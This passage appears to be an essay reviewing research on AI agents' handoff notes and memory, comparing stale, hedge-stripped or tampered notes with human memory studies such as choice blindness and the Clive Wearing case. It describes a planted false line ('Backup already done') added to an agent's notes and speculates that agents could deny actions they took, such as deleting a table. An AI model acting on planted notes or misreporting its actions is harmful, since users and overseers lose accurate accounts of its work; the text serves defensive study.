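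Kwon's stronger warning told agents that the memory was unreliable, that they must not trust it, and that they must refer any decision that depended on it. Every decision depended on the memory, so the agents stopped granting requests wrongly but also referred every request when the memory was correct. Like the blanket warning in the source-monitoring model, this warning made the agents more suspicious without making them better at telling good notes from bad ones.

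The models did better when they had a second source to consult. Kwon gave three models a staff directory along with the memory and told them to check one against the other. All three decided every request correctly and referred none. But the directory was always right, and a second source would help much less if someone had filled it in from the same faulty memory.

Zhan and colleagues had more success with a label than Kwon did, but their label specified what a memory could authorize. An agent has less to work out from a label like that than from "unverified", which casts doubt on a claim without indicating what to do about it.

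Kwon's study is a small project by one person. The scenarios are invented, and most have only a few dozen requests. Kwon also turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so the percentages are exact for these scenarios but aren't estimates of how often agents make such mistakes in real work. The difference between flat and hedged wording remained when Kwon turned the randomness back on. How often real notes lose a hedge that matters is still unknown.

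### A correct link to an outdated record

If line 3 had included a link to the search results, the agent could check the claim's basis. But it would still have to open the link, and an agent with hundreds of notes can't do that for every one.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied how agents choose. Each agent worked for an invented software company and inherited six one-line memories, all linked to their original records. One memory described a discount that had brought in customers but hurt renewals, and advised against using it again. The link led to the right experiment, but a new analysis on day 68 had found that the fall in renewals was an error. The discount was approved as a result, but nobody updated the memory.

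On day 76 the agent could request the records behind two memories. If it asked once about the discount, the archive returned the old record, a notice that that record was out of date, and the new analysis. Three days later a competitor cut its prices, and the agent had to choose a response.

When allowed two requests, six models looked up the discount record in only 20% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random. When the memory had a neutral remark in place of the bad result and the prohibition, they looked it up 67% of the time. When the prohibition was out of date and the agents chose their own checks, 77% of decisions followed the old memory. However, in the first run, all 32 agents that had found the correction followed it.

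Nakayashiki's earlier work suggests that agents mostly check the memories that support what they already plan to do. In one published example consistent with this, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to improve the messages inside the product, and checked the memories about those messages and about a shorter onboarding process for new customers. It cited a memory about discounts as a reason to avoid them, but didn't ask for the record behind that memory.

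Nakayashiki also had the software use one of the agent's two requests to fetch the discount record. Decisions that followed the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. This shows how much the choice of checks mattered, but it isn't a usable remedy, because the software had to know in advance which memory was out of date. Ten other models showed the same effect, though some missed the record far more often than others.

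The neglect depended on how scarce the checks were. A later experiment varied the number of requests, with these results:

| Records the agent could request | Requested the discount record | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

The agents seem to have treated the prohibition as something to check after more pressing questions. Showing them the date of the latest record behind each memory didn't measurably help, even though a careful reader could have seen which records were newer than the memories. A one-sentence instruction to prioritize memories that limit an available action worked much better. With two requests, agents given this instruction made the decision the current record supported in all 150 cases, compared with 16 of 150 without it.

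The instruction worked partly because the outdated memory happened to limit the most tempting action. It would help less if the outdated memory were an ordinary fact. Nakayashiki, the study's author, also told the agents that their inherited memories were "generally reliable", which may have made them less inclined to check. The scenarios were invented, so the experiments can't be used to estimate how often real notes go out of date.

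Line 3, by contrast, supports removing something. If the shop agent already plans to delete the mailer, it may be more likely to check line 3 than a warning such as "Don't remove the mailer; billing needs it." An outdated warning would leave the shop with a service it doesn't need, while an outdated line 3 could lead the agent to delete one that somebody has started using again, so it would help if agents do check such notes more often. Nakayashiki didn't test that case. Kwon's lapsed role comes closest, but there the agent had no other record to consult.

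### Why agents can keep what people lose

A person can forget a claim and its source at different rates, and she has little control over either rate. She can try to make the source more memorable. In an experiment by Rothkopf, Fisher and Billington, people watched three speakers on either one television monitor or three. They remembered the statements equally well in both cases, but with three monitors they were much better at remembering who had made each statement. But a person can't inspect her memory to see which sources she has already forgotten.

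The shop agent lost its "probably" at an identifiable moment, the compaction. The transcript had contained the search, its results and the agent's doubt, but the summary stated the claim flatly. A developer could have caught the error by comparing the two texts. In that respect, the agent's loss is easier to prevent than the human one.

Kwon tried to prevent this by telling the model that extracts facts to keep any hedge or attribution in the user's words. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agents more often referred the request to someone else. They kept acting on statements the user had made confidently, so the instruction hadn't just made everything sound doubtful. Some hedges still disappeared.

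Developers can also store the doubt separately. Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, describes an agent program called CheetahClaws that saves a confidence value and a measure of recency with each memory and uses them to rank memories and settle conflicts. The software can act on these values whether or not the model uses them. If a value only appeared beside an unhedged sentence in the prompt, it might have as little effect as Kwon's "unverified" tag.

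Writing the doubt into the claim is probably safer. The summarizer could have replaced line 3 with "A text search of the shop's code on 3 March found no calls to the report-mailer; scheduled jobs not checked." From this, the resumed agent can see what the conclusion was based on and where to look next. If someone adds a scheduled job on 4 March that uses the mailer, "The report-mailer service is unused" becomes false, but the longer sentence is still an accurate account of the search, and its date gives the agent a reason to run the search again.

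## Recognising one's own past writing and noticing changes to it

The agent wrote the first four lines of the handoff note but not line 5, "Backup already done, skip the backup step". It would have to notice that it didn't write that line, even though the line is in its own file. People are bad at noticing such changes too, sometimes within a minute of making the original record.

### Altered diaries, statements and opinions

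Researchers have used diaries to test whether people recognise their own past writing and notice changes to it. Barclay and Wellman (1986) had people record everyday events and later showed them a mixture of real and altered entries. The diarists recognised most of the real entries but also accepted many of the altered ones. Conway and colleagues (1996) tested two diarists in a similar way, mixing invented entries with true ones.

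Someone who accepts a false diary entry months later may have forgotten the day. Lunches with a colleague are also much alike, so an altered entry may describe something that happened on a different date. Other experimenters have used shorter delays and changed the record without warning.

In *Memory blindness*, Cochran and colleagues (2016) showed people slides of a crime. The participants reported details or picked a suspect from a lineup, then read altered versions of their own reports. They could miss the changes, and their later memories shifted toward the altered reports. Scientific American relates this to police officers changing a witness's statement. The witness may not notice the change and may come to remember the false version.

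Explaining an altered answer may strengthen the false memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), participants accepted altered versions of their answers about an event they had witnessed, then explained them. Misleading information distorts memory more when people trust its source, and here the participants were in effect the source.

The name "memory blindness" comes from choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they haven't received what they chose. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one. They missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and they still hadn't detected 70% after the experiment. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

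Faces are hard to describe, so perhaps people never had a firm reason for their choice. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used the same trick on moral opinions. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight crime. When a participant turned the page, a slip of paper bearing the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing reversed statements beside the participant's unchanged ratings. Someone who had agreed that the state should forbid surveillance now appeared to have agreed that the state should permit it.

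Participants read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. They corrected, or later claimed to have noticed, a little under half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Independent judges who didn't know the original ratings agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

A lack of opinion doesn't explain most of the missed reversals, because Hall and colleagues excluded neutral ratings. The undetected reversals shifted ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the scale. Participants caught more reversals of their stronger ratings, but still missed 31% when they had originally chosen 1 or 9.

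Even the people who noticed a reversal almost never suspected the questionnaire. They said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. They corrected that answer but had no reason to doubt the rest of the page.

Forgetting doesn't seem to explain all of this. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) discusses a field study in which an experimenter changed people's choices from a lineup. People who had identified the right person were more likely to report the change at the end, but those who noticed it immediately had been no more accurate than those who missed it.

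A participant in Hall's study could also notice a reversal without remembering the rating, by reading the statement and disagreeing with it. A reader can't do this when the record contains only arbitrary facts.

### A word slipped into a list

The closest human experiment to line 5 is in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019). Students listened to about 20 unrelated words and typed each one into a file. The screen then went dark while they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When it came back on, they used the file to report the words they had heard. They did this four times. During the last count, the experimenter added a word to the file.

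In the first experiment, all 72 students copied out the added word. Their confidence that they had heard it averaged 79% when it was in the middle of the list and 46% when it came first. Nineteen students rated their confidence at 0%. They may have copied the word because they trusted the file over their own memories, or because they thought that copying it was the task.

Risko and colleagues then told the students that the last list might contain an added word and asked them to find it. They chose correctly 53% of the time when the added word came first and 28% when it was in the middle. Guessing would have succeeded about 5% of the time, so some students evidently had useful information that they hadn't acted on.

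In the third experiment, 120 students judged the words one at a time, first with the file in front of them and later without it. The table shows how often they said a word had been on the last list.

| Type of word | With the file | Without the file |
|---|---|---|
| Heard and typed | 98% | 70% |
| Added by the experimenter | 78% | 48% |
| Heard on the previous list | not tested | 35% |
| Never heard or typed | not tested | 4% |

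Students almost never said they had heard a new word when they answered from memory alone, but they usually did when the word appeared in their own file. Almost half still said they had heard it after the file was gone. Students who had accepted the word with the file were about twice as likely to accept it later as those who had rejected it (54% versus 26%).

Risko and colleagues suggest several reasons why people miss a word added to their file. People who expect to keep a file may put less effort into remembering its contents. They also expect to forget some of it, so an unfamiliar word doesn't seem suspicious. And the file had been right in three earlier rounds. *The Perception of Reduced Reliability in an External Store Reduces Vulnerability*, a later series of experiments, found that people were harder to fool when they considered the store less reliable. They may have looked more carefully,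 or become more willing to reject any word, including their own.

The formulas from the source-monitoring model give a rough measure of how well the students could identify a word's source. The file showed them every word, so D is 1, and d is the difference between 98% and 78%, or 0.20. The guessing parameter a is about 0.98. On these estimates, the students could identify the source of about one word in five and nearly always assumed that the rest were genuine.

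### What models answer when asked

Experimenters have tested whether language models can recognise their own text, usually by mixing it with text from people or other models. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) review the early results in *Style, Not Self*. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that GPT-4 scored 73.5% at recognising its own summaries without training for the task. That same year, Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition in ten models, and suspected that the models were choosing the answer they thought was best.

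Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500, then judged its own texts and the other models'. When asked whether they had written a text, most models usually answered no. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok almost never identified a text as their own, whereas GLM identified nearly half of all the texts as its own, regardless of which model had written them.

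Average accuracy was 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. Bai and colleagues compare this with the 90% that a model would score by always answering no, since nine texts in ten came from other models. But a model can have some ability to recognize its own writing and still score below 90%. For example, a model that recognized 80% of its own texts and wrongly claimed 20% of the others would score 80%. The F1 scores are stronger evidence that the models lack this ability. F1 penalizes both missed texts and false claims, and every model scored below 30%, while the model in the example would score about 44%.

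The models did no better when they had to pick the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning suggests that they associated good writing with famous names. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 on the grounds that OpenAI hadn't released it yet. In another, it leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". This caution is sensible, but it makes a denial from GPT-5 very weak evidence about who wrote the text.

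### Quality and surface style

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement between earlier studies to how each one asked models to identify their own text. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. A model saw either two answers, one of them its own, or a single answer. The answers appeared either in a user message or under the assistant label, as if the model had just given them. Models generally did better with pairs than with single answers, and better when the answers appeared in a user message than under the assistant label.

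They also tended to claim the better answer. When St. Amand and colleagues asked the same models which of two answers was better, the results closely matched their claims of authorship. Strong models therefore seemed to recognize themselves when paired with weak ones, while weak models did worse than chance against strong ones. Quality may not explain the whole effect, since the study estimated that most models would still beat chance against an equally strong opponent when shown pairs of answers. When models saw a single answer under the assistant label, every such estimate was within five percentage points of chance.

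That last condition most closely matches the situation of an agent reading a summary under the assistant label, with no second version to compare it with. Some systems label the notes differently, so the exact figure may not apply to them.

Barkhordar and Thapa used short Python programs to look for the cues. When five models were shown single programs and had to identify their own, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on their own code and on other models' code) was between 49% and 58%, where 50% is chance. GPT-5 never labelled a program as its own in 1,668 attempts. Grok 4 Fast had the best result, on a set of problems where it labelled 89% of its own programs as its own, but also 72% of other models' programs.

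This works out at a d of 0.17, not far below the students' 0.20. The students' balanced accuracy by the same measure was 60%. The comparison is loose because the students didn't know that anyone might have changed their file, while the question prompted the models to doubt who wrote the code. Grok's score was also the best of 15, and most of the others were close to zero.

When the models had to pick their own program from a pair, their scores ranged from 29% to 84%, depending mainly on whose program was longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually picked the longer, better documented program, so it was right 84% of the time against DeepSeek's short programs but only 32% of the time against GPT-5's. GPT-5 picked its own program over Grok's 82% of the time, probably because GPT-5 always included a docstring, a short explanation inside the program.

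Barkhordar and Thapa then removed the docstrings, comments and similar features, and gave the variables neutral names. GPT-5's score against Grok fell to 45%. A simple statistical classifier, trained on labeled programs, could still tell GPT-5's stripped code from other models' code more than 93% of the time. So the code still contained evidence of which model wrote it, but GPT-5 couldn't use it.

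Models can even tell two styles apart and still attach the wrong names. When Barkhordar and Thapa asked GPT-5.3-Codex which of two programs Claude Opus 4.6 had written, it was right only 8% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the model must have been detecting a real difference. It may have associated Claude with docstrings, which Claude Haiku nearly always wrote and Opus almost never did.

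### A signal inside the model

The evidence also exists in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had small open models write one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They then fed each model its own summaries and the BBC's, and trained a simple classifier on the resulting activations. Given one summary of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly about 99% of the time, even without the article.

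This test compared each model's text only with human text, so a model could pass it by recognizing machine writing in general. It doesn't show that a model can tell its own writing from other models'.

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three small models one text at a time and asked each model whether it had written the text. The models' average accuracy was between 39% and 49%. The researchers then used labeled examples to find patterns in the activations that distinguished a model's own texts, and altered the activations to push the model toward the answer that matched the pattern. This raised average accuracy to between 66% and 88%.

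Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of their own text but that this awareness is lost before they answer. A simpler explanation is that the models' activations carry information about authorship that is already in the text. Barkhordar and Thapa's classifier used only short sequences of characters and no language model, so the text itself contains a lot of this information, and a model that reads it will naturally carry some of it in its activations. Zhou's procedure then learns from labeled examples which patterns go with which author, and the model may never have connected those patterns with itself.

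The findings are compatible because the experiments tested different things. A classifier can learn an author's style from labeled examples and detect it in the text or in the activations. A model that simply answers a question has no such examples, so it relies on quality, length or a tendency not to claim authorship. When it compares two texts, those cues sometimes happen to point to its own. The 2024 reports of self-recognition probably reflect a mix of real recognition and cues that happened to give the right answer, and they tested models that developers have long since replaced.

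Ardoin and colleagues also measured perplexity, or how unexpected each summary was to the model, on the assumption that a model's own words should be more predictable to it. With the original article available, perplexity separated the model's summaries from human ones almost perfectly. Without the article, the method performed at or below chance. Perplexity is perhaps the nearest thing a model has to a feeling of familiarity. If this result applies to handoff notes, this signal would fail when a resumed agent needs it, because the reset removes the work that made the words predictable.

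### What recognizing a style would tell the agent

Even if all these problems disappeared and the agent could identify its model's style perfectly, it couldn't be sure who wrote line 5. Thousands of task threads may use the same model at once, and they all share its style. The line would match that style even if another team's agent running on the same model had added it to the shared file, or if an attacker had generated it with that model.

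One can put a limit on what style is worth. Let s be the share of other authors' notes that came from the same model. A perfect judge of style accepts every note the agent wrote (assuming the developer hasn't changed models), and it also accepts a share s of the others. The difference between these rates gives d:

d = 1 − s

d is 0.5 if half of the other authors' notes came from the same model, and 0 if they all did. When d is 0, a perfect judge of style does no better than a judge who accepts every note.

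Changing models causes the opposite error. If the developer upgraded the model halfway through the job, the earlier notes belong to the thread but are in an older model's style, so an agent judging carefully by style would reject them. Handwriting is a more useful cue because it normally stays with one person. Clive Wearing could recognise his own handwriting even in entries he disowned.

Line 5 would be hard to attribute by style because it has only seven words, and the tests above used longer passages. "Backup already done" is also phrased as almost anyone would phrase it. Judging authorship by quality could make things worse. If models judge notes as they judge code, adding a time and a file name to the false line might make it look more like the agent's own work.

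The next compaction could erase even a clear clue to who wrote a note. If a person typed line 5 in a style quite unlike the agent's and the model then reworded it, a perfect judge of style would attribute the line to the model. That would be correct for the wording, but the content came from the person.

A developer could try to give each thread its own style. Ardoin and colleagues took identical copies of a model, added a different random pattern to each copy's activations as it wrote, and trained a classifier to tell the copies' texts apart. With two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was right about 99% of the time on whole texts, but it became less accurate as the number of copies grew. The method requires access to the model's activations, and if the agent rewrote line 5, the new wording would carry the agent's pattern. For a notes file, it is easier to have the software record who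 saved each line.

### Whether an agent is worse placed than a person

Risko's students missed most added words, but they had some memory of the list, which probably helped them choose the right word more often than chance once they knew there might be one. Unlike the students, a resumed agent has no memory of the original text. If it is told that someone may have added a line, it can only look for one that seems out of place, and a line that fits the job and the style won't stand out.

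A resumed agent may be better at noticing changes to opinions in its notes than changes to reports of events. A person in Hall's study could read a reversed statement and realize that she disagreed with it. An agent running on the same model that wrote the notes could similarly disagree with "Never make backups before deleting data", because it would probably reach the opposite conclusion if it thought about the question again. This is a guess, and Hall's participants show how easily people can start defending a position just because it appears under their name. Rethinking also wouldn't help with "Backup already done", because the agent can't work out by reasoning alone whether somebody made a backup on Monday.

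False records also affect people and agents differently once the records are gone. Almost half of Risko's students still accepted the added word after they had lost the file. An agent has no separate memory to contaminate, so if someone deletes line 5 before the next session, that session will be free of it. But an agent that has already believed the line may have written other notes based on it. "Skipped the backup because it was already done" is a true record of what the agent did, but a later session could mistake it for a second piece of evidence that the backup exists. Deleting line 5 would then leave the false claim in the later note. Saha's agent carried its invented numbering scheme from summary to summary in much the same way.

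### Keeping the original

Unlike the human participants, an agent can detect changes to its notes without remembering them or recognizing a style. The software can save a copy of the notes at the end of a session and compare it with the file at the start of the next. If the copy has four lines and the file has five, somebody added a line between sessions.

A stored hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, would show that the file had changed but not where. A full copy would show which line changed, and an edit history can also show when that line appeared and which account saved it. Suppose the history shows that lines 1 to 4 date from 6 p.m. on Monday and that an account called "deploy-bot" added line 5 at 2 a.m. The agent can then rule itself out as the author of line 5 and ask whoever runs deploy-bot about it.

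This works only if the history records who made each change. If every agent in the company saves files under one shared account, the history will show a change at 2 a.m. but not which agent made it. Anyone who can edit both the notes and the saved copy can hide a change, so the copy has to be stored where the agents and their tools can't change it.

A saved copy also can't reveal a false line that entered the notes before the save. If the summarizer copied the sentence "Backup already done" from a web page into the notes, the history would correctly show that the agent's own session had saved it. Catching the error requires the transcript, where the sentence still appears as part of a tool result.

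Keeping the original text helps only if someone compares it with the current version. Hall's participants had the original statements stuck to the back of their clipboards the whole time, but they had no reason to look there. An agent with a complete edit history might also see no reason to look at it, or might have too many other things to check. It is safer for the software to compare the files automatically and show the result next to each changed line, for example "added since your last session by deploy-bot".

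None of these checks would catch line 2, the false approval, because the agent wrote it and nobody has changed it since. Line 5 could be correct if deploy-bot makes the backups, so the agent still has to find the backup and check that it opens.

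## Disowning entries one did write

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and disown a record they did make, either by denying that they made it or by refusing to stand by it. A resumed agent would disown line 1 of the handoff note, "Ran the checkout tests; all 48 passed", if it told the user it had never run those tests. The best-known human case is the English musician Clive Wearing, who spent years crossing out entries in his own diary.

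### A diary of first awakenings

Wearing was an expert on Renaissance music and ran his own ensemble in London. In March 1985, when he was in his mid-forties, he developed a headache that doctors mistook for flu. In Radiolab's *Clive* (2010), his wife Deborah recalls that by the fifth day he didn't know her name or his own address. He had herpes encephalitis, a viral brain infection that destroyed most of his memory of the past and left him able to remember new experiences for only a few seconds.

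In the hospital, Deborah and the staff put a diary by Wearing's bed and encouraged him to use it. He would look at his watch and write down the time, noting that he had just woken up for the first time. A minute later he would feel that he had only now woken up, and would write that down too. In *The Abyss*, Oliver Sacks (2007) quotes entries in which Wearing was "properly awake" at 2:10 in the afternoon, "finally awake" at 2:14 and "completely awake" at 2:35. In another entry, he wrote that he awoke for the first time at 9:40 in the evening, "despite my previous claims". He crossed this out, wrote that he had been fully conscious at 10:35, and then crossed that out as well. The diary soon ran to hundreds of nearly identical pages.

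Wearing wrote entries such as "10:06. Awake first time." He was awake at 10:06, but he had been awake many times before. When he crossed the entry out a minute later, he was right to reject "first time", but he also rejected the fact that he had been awake at 10:06. In a film clip from the publisher Macmillan, someone who knows his routine describes him looking at an entry from two minutes earlier and insisting, "That wasn't me." He would then underline the new entry, in which he had made the same mistake.

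In a 1986 documentary, Deborah read him an entry from the diary and asked if he had written it. He said that he had no consciousness of it and that she was showing it to him for the first time. When she asked whether it was in his handwriting, he replied, "Yes it is, but I know nothing about it at all." She then asked how it had got there. According to Radiolab's transcript, he answered "I did it" and added a remark about the doctors that makes little sense. That answer is weak evidence, because Radiolab warns that its transcripts are done in a rush and may contain errors. As Deborah went on, he grew angry and insisted that he had never seen the book.

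*Clive Wearing*, a student magazine article (Lowes, 2012), gives a similar account. Wearing recognized the handwriting as his own but insisted that he had been unconscious when he wrote the entries.

### Three claims about an entry

A diarist who reads an old entry can usually make three claims about it.

- **"I wrote this"** is a claim about the past, and handwriting or a witness can support it.
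- **"I remember writing this"** is a claim about what she can recall now.
- **"I stand by this"** is a claim about whether she still accepts what the entry says.

The three claims normally go together, so people rarely need to tell them apart. But a woman who finds her teenage diary may recognize her handwriting and readily accept that she wrote it, even though she has no memory of a particular evening and disagrees with every opinion on the page.

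Wearing accepted the evidence for the first claim. He rightly denied the second, because he had no memory of writing the entry. But he mistakenly took his lack of memory as proof that he hadn't been conscious, so he refused to stand by anything he had written earlier. In a passage that Sacks quotes, Deborah explains that he had "no evidence in his own mind of ever being awake before".

### Why he rejected what he had written

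In *Prominent and persistent loss of past awareness in amnesia* (2008), Wilson, Kopelman and Kapur considered whether Wearing's belief that he had only just woken up was a delusion, a result of impaired consciousness, or a coping strategy. The film, Sacks's visit and the results of 21 years of tests offer some evidence on this question.

Psychologists who had followed Wearing for nine years concluded that his belief about waking was a delusion, a fixed belief that survives clear evidence against it, and not simply a consequence of amnesia. The belief lasted for many years, even though Deborah repeatedly explained his condition to him and the diary was full of his own handwriting. Early in his illness, she found him covering and uncovering a chocolate in his palm. He could feel that it hadn't moved, but each time he lifted his hand he was sure he saw a new one. He also had symptoms that amnesia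 doesn't explain. According to Save My Exams' *The Multi-Store Model of Memory Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*, a revision note that summarizes the 2008 study, he heard music that wasn't there. Sacks suspected damage to the frontal lobes, which can lead to delusions.

The commentary in the Macmillan film counts against this explanation. It describes waking up as Wearing's analogy for having no memory. On this view, he meant that he felt *as if* he had just woken up, a feeling he had grown used to. But someone only using a figure of speech would have little reason to cross out the previous entry.

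Wearing could read, play the piano and tell the time, and he scored in the normal range on intelligence tests, so his impaired consciousness can't have been ordinary drowsiness or confusion. He may have lacked a sense of himself as someone who continues from one moment to the next. Save My Exams reports that the study linked his condition to the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's idea of an "autobiographical self". Wearing said something similar in the documentary when Deborah told him he had been conscious all along. To him, being conscious meant that the person was "actually connected with it", and he was not connected with anything that had happened before.

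Sacks offers a related explanation. Wearing's perceptions vanished so quickly that he could hardly think at all, and drawing a conclusion from handwriting takes thought. This may have been true when he was at his worst, but in the recorded exchange he understood Deborah's questions, examined the writing and said it was his. He still rejected the conclusion that he had written the entries.

As a coping strategy, the belief that he had just woken up would have given him an explanation for the frightening fact that he remembered nothing. Wearing later relied on other stock phrases to manage conversations, and Deborah called his favorite topics stepping stones. He also became much more cheerful and sociable between 1986 and 2005, while his memory hardly improved, so the way he lived with the condition could evidently change even when the condition didn't. But the belief doesn't seem to have comforted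 him. He often compared his state to death, and the staff at his residence judged his mood by counting how many times he did so.

These explanations can all be partly true. A guess that began as an attempt to make sense of an empty past could have become a delusion. But the 1998 interview in the Macmillan film makes it less likely that he simply didn't know time had passed. Asked how long he had been in this state, he said years. He correctly guessed that he had fallen ill in the mid-1980s and that it was now the 1990s. He apparently knew that years had gone by but believed he hadn't experienced any of them.

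### Most people with amnesia do not do this

Severe amnesia alone doesn't lead people to disown their records. Sacks points out that people with amnesia can't observe their memory loss but can infer it, for example from an empty coffee cup or from diary entries in their own handwriting. They usually reach plausible conclusions about what they must have been doing, but Wearing always concluded that he had just woken up.

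Other patients respond to memory loss differently. Sacks describes a man who, within a few minutes, took him for a friend, a customer in his delicatessen, a kosher butcher and another doctor, and who had no idea that anything was wrong. Rathbone and colleagues (2009) contrast Wearing with K.C., a patient who couldn't recall specific events from his life but still knew his own character accurately, as his ratings of his personality matched his mother's ratings of him. Some people with amnesia also learn to run their daily lives from a notebook, which they couldn't do if they disowned their earlier entries.

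Wearing disowned his entries because he could not remember writing them and was convinced that he had not been conscious until that moment. All patients with severe amnesia and all resumed agents share the missing memory, but very few patients share the conviction. Anyone who argues that agents will behave like Wearing has to identify something in them that could have the same effect as that conviction.

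### Who did it?

There is also a philosophical reason why a note is easier to disown than a memory. In *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970), the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced quasi-memory to defend the theory, which goes back to John Locke, that memory makes someone the same person over time. Joseph Butler had objected in the eighteenth century that this theory is circular, because a person can remember only her own experiences, so calling something a memory already assumes that she had the experience.

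Shoemaker's answer was to define something just like memory without this assumption. Derek Parfit's later version, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), has three conditions. A person quasi-remembers an experience if

1. she seems to remember having it,
2. somebody did have it, and
3. her apparent memory depends on that experience in the right kind of way.

The "somebody" doesn't have to be her. In Parfit's example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. She then seems to remember a storm in Venice that only Paul saw. If she knows about the operation, she can quasi-remember the storm and still conclude that she wasn't there.

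Ordinary recollection doesn't seem to allow Jane's question. Suppose a man remembers, from the inside, slamming a door. He may be wrong about the day, or about whether the door slammed at all. But it would be strange for him to say, "I remember the slamming clearly, but I need to find out whether I did it." He never had to identify the person who slammed the door, so he couldn't have picked the wrong person. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification.

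A note doesn't have this immunity. "Ran the checkout tests" doesn't specify who ran them, so a reader could be right that somebody did but wrong about who. The line isn't a quasi-memory either, because reading it doesn't give a resumed agent even an apparent memory of running the tests. The agent learns about them much as it would learn about a colleague's work, and it needs further evidence to conclude that it ran them itself.

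### A patient whose memories did not feel like his

The case of a patient known as R.B. suggests that even ordinary recollections may not always feel like one's own. Stanley Klein and Shaun Nichols described him in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* (2012). After a car hit his bicycle and injured him, R.B. could picture scenes from his past clearly, but they didn't feel as if they belonged to him. He compared his memory of a childhood day at the beach to a photograph of another family's vacation. His memories of studying at MIT were vivid too, but felt like something his parents might have told him about their own time at college. Over the following months, the sense of ownership returned one memory at a time, in no obvious order.

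Klein and Nichols argue that a memory's content is separate from the feeling that the memory is one's own, and that injury can remove the feeling but leave the content. If so, a person can remember an event from a first-person perspective without the sense of having been there.

This evidence calls for caution because it comes mainly from one man's attempts to describe an unusual experience. An experience that felt like imagining his parents' college days may have involved more imagining than remembering. He might also have felt generally detached from his past, as people with depersonalization do, without any specific fault in memory. Rebecca Roache, in *Memory and mineness in personal identity* (2016), argues that Klein and Nichols's interpretation of his experience is implausible.

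Even on their interpretation, R.B. didn't disown his past. He had the memory of going to MIT without the feeling, but he never doubted that he had gone, since the fact fitted everything else he knew about his life. Wearing had the evidence of his own handwriting but no memory of writing the entries, and he refused to accept that he had written them. The table compares the cases with a resumed agent's.

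| Case | "I wrote (or did) this" | "I remember it" | "I stand by this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people with severe amnesia, reading their own diary | They infer it | No | Usually |
| Wearing, reading his diary | He accepts the handwriting | No | No |
| R.B., recalling MIT | He accepts it as a fact | He recalls the scenes, but they don't feel like his | He doesn't dispute that it happened |
| A resumed agent, reading line 1 | It can infer it if there is a log or edit history | No | It depends on whether the code has changed |

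R.B.'s case suggests that a missing feeling of ownership does little harm if the person trusts other evidence. An agent with no such feeling could behave just as sensibly.

### From a missing memory to a denial

The argument that resumed agents will disown true entries needs four premises.

1. A resumed agent doesn't remember doing what its notes record.
2. Some true entries conflict with something else that the agent takes to be true.
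3. When that happens, the agent rejects the entry.
4. It rejects it by denying that it acted, and not in some milder way, such as by calling the entry out of date.

The first premise is true of every resumed agent, but most amnesic patients are in the same position and still accept their diaries as their own. The premise shows only that the agent has no memory that could stop it from disowning entries it wrote.

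The third premise looks doubtful as a general rule. The agents that Cerruti and colleagues and Kwon tested erred the other way, trusting false notes too much. However, the agents in these experiments had no strong reason to think the notes were wrong, and no one asked them whether they had done what the notes described. Models often deny having written a text when experimenters ask them directly, but saying "I didn't write this paragraph" is different from saying "I didn't run those tests".

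Whether agents disown entries they wrote therefore depends mostly on the second premise, and on what could conflict with a true entry as strongly as Wearing's conviction conflicted with his diary.

The closest match is a belief inferred from the gap in memory itself. Wearing found no earlier waking moments in his mind and concluded that there hadn't been any. An agent could look through its context window, find no test command or output, and conclude that it never ran the tests. Developers have good reason to train agents not to claim work they haven't done, and during an uninterrupted run, "there is no test output above, so I haven't run the tests" is sound reasoning. It isn't sound after a compaction, because the output would be missing whether or not the agent had run the tests. An agent that had learned the rule without learning this exception would make Wearing's mistake. This is a conjecture,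 but experiments could easily test it.

A second possibility is a false belief about the agent itself, like GPT-5's belief that OpenAI hadn't released it yet. A model might also have learned from old text that language models can't run programs, and so decide that someone else wrote line 1 or that it was made up. A developer could accidentally cause the same error by providing a tool for running tests in the first session but not the second. The agent may then reason that because it can't run tests now, it never could. Like a delusion, a false belief that comes from training is hard to correct in practice, because it is still there after every reset and correcting the agent in one session doesn't help the next.

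An agent might also disown an entry because the act seems out of character. Suppose its notes include "Deleted the old orders table", and the agent is confident that it would never do that without permission. It might then deny the entry. People who were sure they would keep a promise might also deny breaking it, except that they usually remember doing so. This may be the most worrying case, because the agent would be most likely to deny the actions that a user needs to hear about.

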